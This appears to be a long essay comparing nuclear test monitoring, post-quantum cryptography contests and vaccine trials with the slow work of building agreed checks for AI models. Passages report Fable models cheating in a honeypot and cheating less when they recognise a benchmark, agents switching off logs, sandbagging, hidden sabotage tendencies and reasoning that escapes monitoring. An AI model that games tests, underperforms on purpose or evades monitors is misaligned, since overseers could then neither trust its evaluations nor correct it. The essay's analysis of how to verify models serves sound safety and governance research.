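When experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in 1958, they had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion. They also disagreed about how small an explosion the monitoring system had to detect. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. The British proposed 160 to 170 stations, which they thought would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on the British plan, but nobody built it.

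Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor nuclear tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. The comprehensive test ban treaty came almost 30 years later. They argue that governments had asked scientists to settle a political question. Seismologists can estimate how many small explosions a network would miss, but whether that number is acceptable depends on what a country fears from its rivals.

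The experts also had to allow for cheating. In 1958 they told explosions from earthquakes mainly by the direction in which the ground first moved. Western delegates pointed out that, at most stations, someone could reverse the recorded direction by switching a few wires. They therefore refused to rely on many stations run by the country under suspicion.

A permanent group of scientific experts started work in Geneva in 1976. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes its three worldwide trials. In 1984 the group exchanged brief summaries of seismic signals, and in 1991 it added full recordings. The last trial, from January 1995 to February 2000, ran a prototype of the nuclear test-ban treaty's data centre. The early trials had to be simple partly because communications were slow; in the 1970s, stations sent their bulletins by telex at 80 bits per second.

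Politics determined when the work could be used. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the negotiations of 1994 to 1996 took advantage of a window of political opportunity. The negotiators drew heavily on the group's results. They also avoided having to agree on a judge, because the treaty lets each member state decide whether a suspicious event was a violation.

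The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only once 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine have not, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. Its monitoring network is already running. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, so the check has worked for years even though the treaty is not in force.

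### Encryption that resists quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could break several widely used kinds of encryption. In December 2016 NIST asked cryptographers around the world to propose replacements. It received 82 proposals and accepted 69 for the first round. Researchers then spent years publicly trying to break them.

In early 2022, during NIST's competition to choose quantum-resistant cryptography standards, a researcher showed how to break Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. That summer two other researchers broke SIKE, another candidate, in about an hour, nearly five years after its designers had submitted it. NIST had announced its first four choices a few weeks earlier, and they included neither Rainbow nor SIKE. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024.

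Much of the delay in NIST's contest came from the checking itself. If NIST had picked its winners in 2020, it could have chosen Rainbow. The contest also had an advantage over treaty talks, because NIST could take advice from everyone and then decide alone.

### The fast case

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. In June the FDA said it would expect a vaccine to prevent or lessen disease in at least 50% of those who received it. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial in late July, using a design like Hill's. They randomly assigned about 43,000 people to get the vaccine or a placebo and waited for some to fall ill. By November there were 170 cases, 8 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. The groups were almost equal in size, so the vaccine had prevented about 95% of cases. Britain authorised the vaccine on 2 December.

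The companies ran the decisive check in under four months, but researchers and regulators had spent decades developing the method. The randomised trial already existed, and nobody had to argue about whether illness was the right thing to count. The authorities that would judge the result also existed and had the legal power to refuse approval.

The trial also went faster because it ran during a pandemic. If people had been catching the virus at a tenth of the rate, it would have needed roughly ten times as long to collect 170 cases. It was still too small to rule out rare side effects. About 22,000 people received the vaccine, so by the rule of three, a side effect that none of them suffered could still have affected one person in 7,000. Doctors recognised a rare inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men, only after millions of people had been vaccinated.

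### Why some checks took so long

Gaps in the science explain only some of the delay. They held up the aircraft committee and NIST, but doctors could run controlled trials long before the law required them, and seismologists were ready decades before the diplomats were.

Progress was easier where people could see failures. If a vaccine doesn't work, people in the trial get sick within weeks. A bomb shakes the ground as an earthquake does, so seismologists could practise on earthquakes every day. Cryptographers can confirm a successful attack by running it, though they can't prove that no attack exists. Ineffective drugs, by contrast, stayed on sale for years because neither doctors nor patients could tell that they didn't work.

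The number of parties mattered mostly when each could block the result. Any one of 44 countries can keep the test-ban treaty from taking effect, whereas a cryptographer who disliked NIST's choice of standard could not block it. A single authority can still be slow, as the FDA was, if it has thousands of products to review and their makers can sue.

Money helped most when people knew what to spend it on. The American government committed more than $10 billion to Covid-19 vaccines, which let companies start manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. The United States and the Soviet Union also paid for much of the research that made seismology a modern science. But the streptomycin trials show that researchers with ample resources can learn less than those with few resources and a better study design.

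Congress passed drug laws within a year of the 1937 poisonings and soon after thalidomide, but the FDA needed most of the 1960s to decide what counted as an adequate study. Junod observes that the agency's powers grew after each disaster, while the science of testing did not speed up to match.

Five hand-picked cases can't show how much each cause contributed, since several causes usually acted at once. The cases also leave out fields that tried to agree on a check and gave up, so an average of these times would probably underestimate how long agreement takes.

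### How far the comparison applies to AI

AI models change faster than any of these products. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. The FDA's criteria required the drug in a trial to have a standard identity, strength and purity, so that the results would apply to what patients later took. The aircraft committee avoided part of the problem of changing models by excluding those that keep learning. Fast turnover doesn't necessarily make a method obsolete, and randomised trials have outlasted thousands of drugs. A new model causes greater difficulty when it defeats the method, for example by recognising the tests or by reasoning in a form that nobody can read.

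Drug trials are a limited precedent for checking AI models, because a drug can't behave differently when it is being tested. Nuclear test monitoring and encryption are closer, since experts in both fields assumed from the start that someone would try to beat the system. But a government can muffle only a fairly small nuclear explosion, because a large one shakes the ground however carefully the government hides its preparations. Nobody has found a signal of deception in AI models that is as hard to suppress.

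The FDA's panels could judge drugs one claim at a time, with about four claims per drug. The bank could do something similar for an agent that only pays invoices, but a regulator would have to choose which few uses of a general-purpose model to check.

AI has a large advantage in how quickly trials can be run. The seismologists ran three global trials in 20 years. The bank can finish its 3,000 test tasks in minutes by running many copies of the agent, and another laboratory with access to the same model can repeat the test that afternoon. This should shorten the work of trying a test, finding its faults and trying again. It helps less with studies of human beginners, such as the eight-week laboratory trial in Boston, and it doesn't help a committee answer 1,800 comments any faster.

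Trials that take little computing also don't guarantee quick discoveries. Attacks on encryption run on computers too, and the attack that broke SIKE needed only an hour of computing. SIKE had survived for nearly five years because nobody had thought of the right attack.

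## How long might agreed methods for AI take?

Nobody can predict when an insight like the one that broke SIKE will come, so any forecast for AI is partly a guess. But the argument that agreed methods will take years doesn't depend on a precise forecast. It has four premises. First, some of the claims that matter most have no valid measure yet. Second, researchers can validate a new measure only by comparing its results with what AI systems later do. Third, rival companies and governments need more time to agree on even a good measure. Fourth, developers keep changing the systems in the meantime, so a method may be out of date before everyone has accepted it.

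If all four premises are true, a government that wants every frontier model to pass an agreed check must wait years or accept a check that proves little. But several of the premises are false for some of the bank's seven claims.

### Claims that nobody can measure yet

The bank can count how often its agent switches off the log in a test. It is more interested in what the agent does when it takes the work to be real, but no existing measure of that has a known error rate. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution considers it crucial that companies keep investing in "scientifically valid" ways of testing their models. She said regulation will have less power without such methods.

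A rule that is easy to check can still fail to protect anyone. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe how states could confirm that a rival's model scored below an agreed mark on a risk test. They add that someone would have to show separately that a low score means a low risk.

People don't always need the missing measure, because they can sometimes limit the harm a model could do. The bank's daily cap on unapproved payments, for example, limits its losses whatever the agent tends to do. Such limits work less well for a developer's own coding agents, which need wide access to company systems to be useful, and they don't work at all once a developer has published a model's weights. The premise is true of a model's propensities, but it matters most where people can't contain the model.

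### Learning whether a test works

Suppose a researcher invents a test for agents with a hidden tendency to sabotage their work. To show that the test works, she needs agents that have the tendency. If she has three and the test catches all three, it could still miss up to 63% of such agents, by the arithmetic behind the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5%, she needs 59 such agents, and the test must catch them all. If one were discovered in real use each year, collecting them would take 59 years.

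She could instead train the 59 agents herself, which might take weeks. This is the best reason to doubt that validation has to be slow. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so a test that catches all 59 could still fail on the first real case. Incidents provide some natural examples, but the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of unreleased OpenAI models, so they count as far fewer independent cases.

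Predictions about common failures can be checked quickly. OpenAI could compare its predicted rates of misbehaviour with the real ones soon after each release. Tests for catastrophic failures cannot be validated this way, because enough catastrophes would have to happen first.

Validation can be slow even when outcomes are easy to observe. In March 2025 METR introduced the "time horizon", which measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person five hours. A computer can score many of these tasks.

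Nineteen months later, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. For the models, tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

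Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examined errors in the human times. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one plausible kind of error would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The measure is therefore better for showing a trend than for setting a pass mark. A law might require extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, but a model measured at 30 hours could have a true horizon of 13 or 69 hours.

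### Agreement among rivals

Huamani and Chan report that Amodei has ranked possible deals between the United States and its adversaries by difficulty. He thinks the easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by a deal to test models before release for risks such as hacking. He thinks a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still, and a general pause the hardest. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told them that the coordination needed for a slowdown is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

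But a check doesn't always need worldwide agreement. One government can act alone, as American officials did with their August framework, and a large bank can require a test in a contract.

Negotiation can also run alongside research. If the research takes three years and the talks take two, doing them together takes three years instead of five. Before a test exists, governments can agree on who gets access, who judges the result and how to report incidents. They will find it harder to agree on a pass mark until they know what the test measures.

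Rivals may also have less reason to cheat than people assume. In an essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, imagines two countries that could race to build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, the chance of human extinction is 50%, and if your rival does, it is 60%. If neither rushes, it is 10%. When your rival is racing, you have a reason to race too. But when your rival holds back, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that.

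With these numbers, each country mainly needs reassurance that the other is holding back. Carlsmith warns that the example fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because that side will race anyway. Better measures of risk could persuade that side, so slow progress on measurement may also slow diplomacy. The premise is strong for a global agreement but weak for a check that one government or customer can impose alone.

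### A moving target

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update on public models, reports that abilities useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR's original data showed time horizons doubling every four months. Other estimates put the doubling time nearer seven months.

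The ten governments took 20 months to write their first guide. In that time, horizons would grow about sevenfold if they doubled every seven months, or 32-fold if they doubled every four.

Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI is improving. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best model's time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative. But the test had so few tasks hard enough for Opus 4.6 that the model's horizon could have been anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours.

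METR has since added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Longer tasks take more time to prepare, because someone has to find out how long people take to do them. Timing an expert on a 200-hour task takes five working weeks. Cotra notes that many of the human times for long tasks were already estimated rather than measured.

The main objection is that these trends exaggerate how fast AI is changing in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons projected from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is growing. If he is right, people may have more time before the most dangerous systems arrive.

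That wouldn't necessarily make a test last longer. A test of propensities can stop working when a new model gets better at recognising it, even if the model is no better at useful work than the last one. In the small honeypot experiment described earlier, the benchmark label barely changed how often Fable 5.1 cheated, but it sharply reduced cheating by Fable 5.2, released a few months later. A matching hash or a proof about the log server doesn't go out of date in this way.

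### What the published estimates are estimates of

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the most optimistic estimate from a detailed study. It concludes that states could verify treaty rules about AI in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require special monitoring hardware in data centres and a shared facility, already inspected by both sides, that could analyse the records without revealing secrets.

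Their summary gives each kind of agreement one rating for today and another for after five years of serious effort. The rating for rules on data-centre computing rises from "no" to "yes". Detecting and responding to computing emergencies rises from "no" to "maybe", and rules on AI-enabled weapons rise only from "very limited" to "limited".

An inspector with this equipment might establish which model a data centre trained and whether the developer ran the required tests on it, but couldn't tell from it whether the tests were any good. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open-ended challenges in evaluating models.

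Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips, one to read the traffic between them and another to measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. States could start on these three with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat.

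The hardware layers still need a lot of research. Engineers must find ways to check that a chip matches its published design, and to tell from network traffic whether a group of chips did only the work its owner declared. They also need ways to detect fake code and data meant to fool an inspector who reruns part of the work. Someone then has to manufacture the sensors, build tamper-proof enclosures and persuade chip makers to adopt new designs. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the hardware layers until this work has made substantial progress.

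The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reports that by some optimistic measures barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. Money could help because researchers know what to build. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster of chips for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. It also proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them without getting caught.

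Other well-known figures describe something else entirely:

| Who | Estimate | What it is an estimate of |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Within a few years, with serious effort | Verifying that states follow rules on AI in data centres |
| Experts behind the UN board's brief | From two years to never | Developing chips that can prove to a rival state what they were used for |
| Amodei | "an extra year or two" | Extra time for alignment research, which he thinks could greatly reduce the risk |
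| Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, cited by IFP | By 2028 | Full automation of AI research |
| A simple METR forecast, cited by IFP | By 2032 | Automation of over 99% of AI research tasks |

Amodei argues that if a slowdown gave developers another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, they could use the time to make the models safer. He does not predict that anyone will be able to prove the models safe by then.

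None of these is an estimate of how long it will take to develop a valid test of a model's propensities. Ryan Greenblatt came closer to the question in 2025, though his argument was about what companies will do. If very powerful AI arrives within a few years, he argued, companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, which show that the risk of catastrophe is very low. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, in TIME in October 2026, similarly doubted that researchers will settle key disputes in time.

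### Could AI do the work faster?

All of this could change if AI does the research. IFP describes an open problem in AI safety on which Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own ideas. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time (five to seven days). Ideas for that problem could be scored, so the models could tell whether each one had worked. Developing a test of hidden tendencies is harder because nobody knows the right answers to score it against.

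METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task close to the one that matters here, and its staff judged the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful, but also that newer models such as Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are somewhat at odds, but they suggest that models weren't yet doing this job well and were improving quickly.

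In *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, Todd (2026) expects the improvement to continue. He argues that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks whose results are hard to check, partly because skills learned on easier tasks carry over. If he is right, AI could design good evaluations well before a committee of people finishes.

Even then, AI can't speed up every step. Suppose a method needs 24 months of research and 12 months of trials and negotiation. If AI makes the research ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the total falls from 36 months to a little over 14. Even faster research couldn't bring the total below the 12 months needed for trials and negotiation.

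Studies with human participants are among the slow steps. The Boston trial took eight weeks because beginners learn slowly and cells take time to grow. Factories also need time to make and install monitoring hardware. How much risk to accept is a political choice, and Carlsmith expects automated labour to help less with politics than with technical work.

Trust is another obstacle. If the bank's supplier has a model design the test that the model itself must pass, someone has to check that it hasn't left a loophole. A small program can check an AI-written proof, but no such program exists for an AI-written test of honesty. A different developer's model could review the test, which would help unless both models had the same flaw.

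AI also speeds up the development of new models. METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. If developers release models twice as often, a 12-month trial covers half as large a share of the models in use when it ends. AI will probably shorten the wait for a method, but the method may not stay useful for as long.

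### When each claim could be checked

The sorting below is a judgement about how long it could take to develop a sound method, assuming that evaluators get the access they need. It excludes the time governments would take to agree on the method worldwide.

| Claim | When | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The version tested is the version released | Now, for the weights | Comparing hashes needs access but no new science; filters and routing need more engineering |
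| The developer's account of its practices is true | Now, for specific promises | Auditors already know how to compare records with conduct |
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | Now, if it falls far short | Existing tests can show a wide gap; near the threshold, results depend on slow human trials |
| Its safeguards hold against determined users | One to three years | Red-teaming works, but testers need an agreed level of effort and a pass mark |
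| Its weights are secure | One to three years, except against the most capable governments | Attempted break-ins are an established method; protective hardware is still in development |
| People can monitor its actions and stop them | One to three years for blocking measures | Engineers can test blocks directly; monitoring a model's reasoning may stop working |
| It does not tend to pursue harmful ends unprompted | No defensible date | Nobody has a validated measure for a model that may recognise the test |

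The range of one to three years comes from comparable work. Ten governments took 20 months to write a guide to a kind of test they already knew how to run, and a standard for red-teaming is a similar job. Harack and colleagues also estimate a few years for data-centre rules. Both estimates assume a serious effort, and at the current level of effort, any of this work could take longer.

Where to place dangerous capabilities is most open to dispute, because a model could underperform on purpose. Further training got AISI's sandbagging models to show their full ability, which is somewhat reassuring. But it doesn't help much with a model close to the threshold, where small differences in testers' skill could change the result.

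There is no defensible date for agreed methods, but they may not be far away. Someone could find a reliable internal sign of deception next month. Other researchers would then have to show that it works on flaws that researchers didn't plant, and that it still works on the next model developers train.

### Pausing until rules exist

Governments also have to decide what to do until the methods are ready. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which has not become law, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set "clear rules and model review processes". The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, according to a summary titled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. People who try to get around the pause or the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

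The pause would give researchers time and remove the pressure to approve a model just because its rivals are on sale. But in the summary, the end of the pause depends on the regulator's rules, with no stated requirement to show first that the reviews work. The regulator could base a clear process on a test that models have learned to recognise, and development would resume. If the regulator instead waited for a valid test of propensities, the pause would have no foreseeable end.

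The ban also depends on measurement. It covers systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Officials would have to test whether a model had reached that level, and METR says such tests are increasingly difficult to build.

### Pacing development

Amodei wants companies to slow down without stopping. Under his plan, developers would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, and governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Altman also supports pacing. He accepts that measures such as safety cases and monitoring have "significant costs", but thinks they are worthwhile.

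In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to help develop the tools for pacing. IFP considers "pacing" vague and proposes a narrower meaning. Experts would first set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move computing power and staff to safety research or useful applications. Under this proposal, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

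Pacing suits the uneven state of verification methods better than a full pause, because a government could slow the work it can't yet check and let the rest continue. Pacing still requires a way to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold. American courts could enforce limits on American companies now, but IFP warns that without better verification technology, pacing between countries could become a euphemism for pausing.

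Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to who would be in charge. In a public reply to Amodei, quoted by Huamani and Chan, he said a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

### Releasing under limits

A government could also allow a release only for the uses it can check, and permit more uses as methods improve. The bank's 90-day trial with capped payments works this way. Carlsmith prefers a similar structure for the most advanced systems, with restraints that continue at each new level of capability and a realistic way to earn approval for the next level. He thinks this is more useful than a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged.

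With this approach, real use provides the outcomes researchers need to validate their tests. But the approach works poorly for published weights and for harms inside the company before any release. Customers and investors will also press whoever enforces the limits to remove them long before a valid test of propensities exists.

### Refusing delay

Opponents of waiting cite competition and lost benefits. The Trump administration has long favoured light regulation, partly to keep ahead of China. Amodei himself believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a delay could cause some deaths even if it prevents others.

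The philosopher Nick Bostrom has analysed this trade-off for people alive today. As Carlsmith describes the argument, safe superintelligence could greatly extend human lives, and people die each year it is delayed. On this view, a slowdown is worthwhile only while it reduces the risk from AI faster than people are dying of other causes. Bostrom concludes that even a perfectly managed delay should generally last a few years at most.

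Carlsmith roughly estimates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to someone who cares mostly about future generations. He bases the range on the share of people who die each year, about 0.75%, and an assumed 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophe unrelated to AI that would end or permanently cripple civilisation. He thinks each of the first few years of a delay could easily reduce the risk by that much, because researchers would solve the easier problems first.

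Carlsmith supports restraint, but he also uses the argument against some of its other advocates, who want a formal proof of safety, or near-total agreement among experts, before development continues. He thinks that standard could do more harm than good if another year of waiting would barely reduce the risk. But his calculation depends on how fast the risk is falling, and a government would have to guess that rate without a valid measure of models' propensities.
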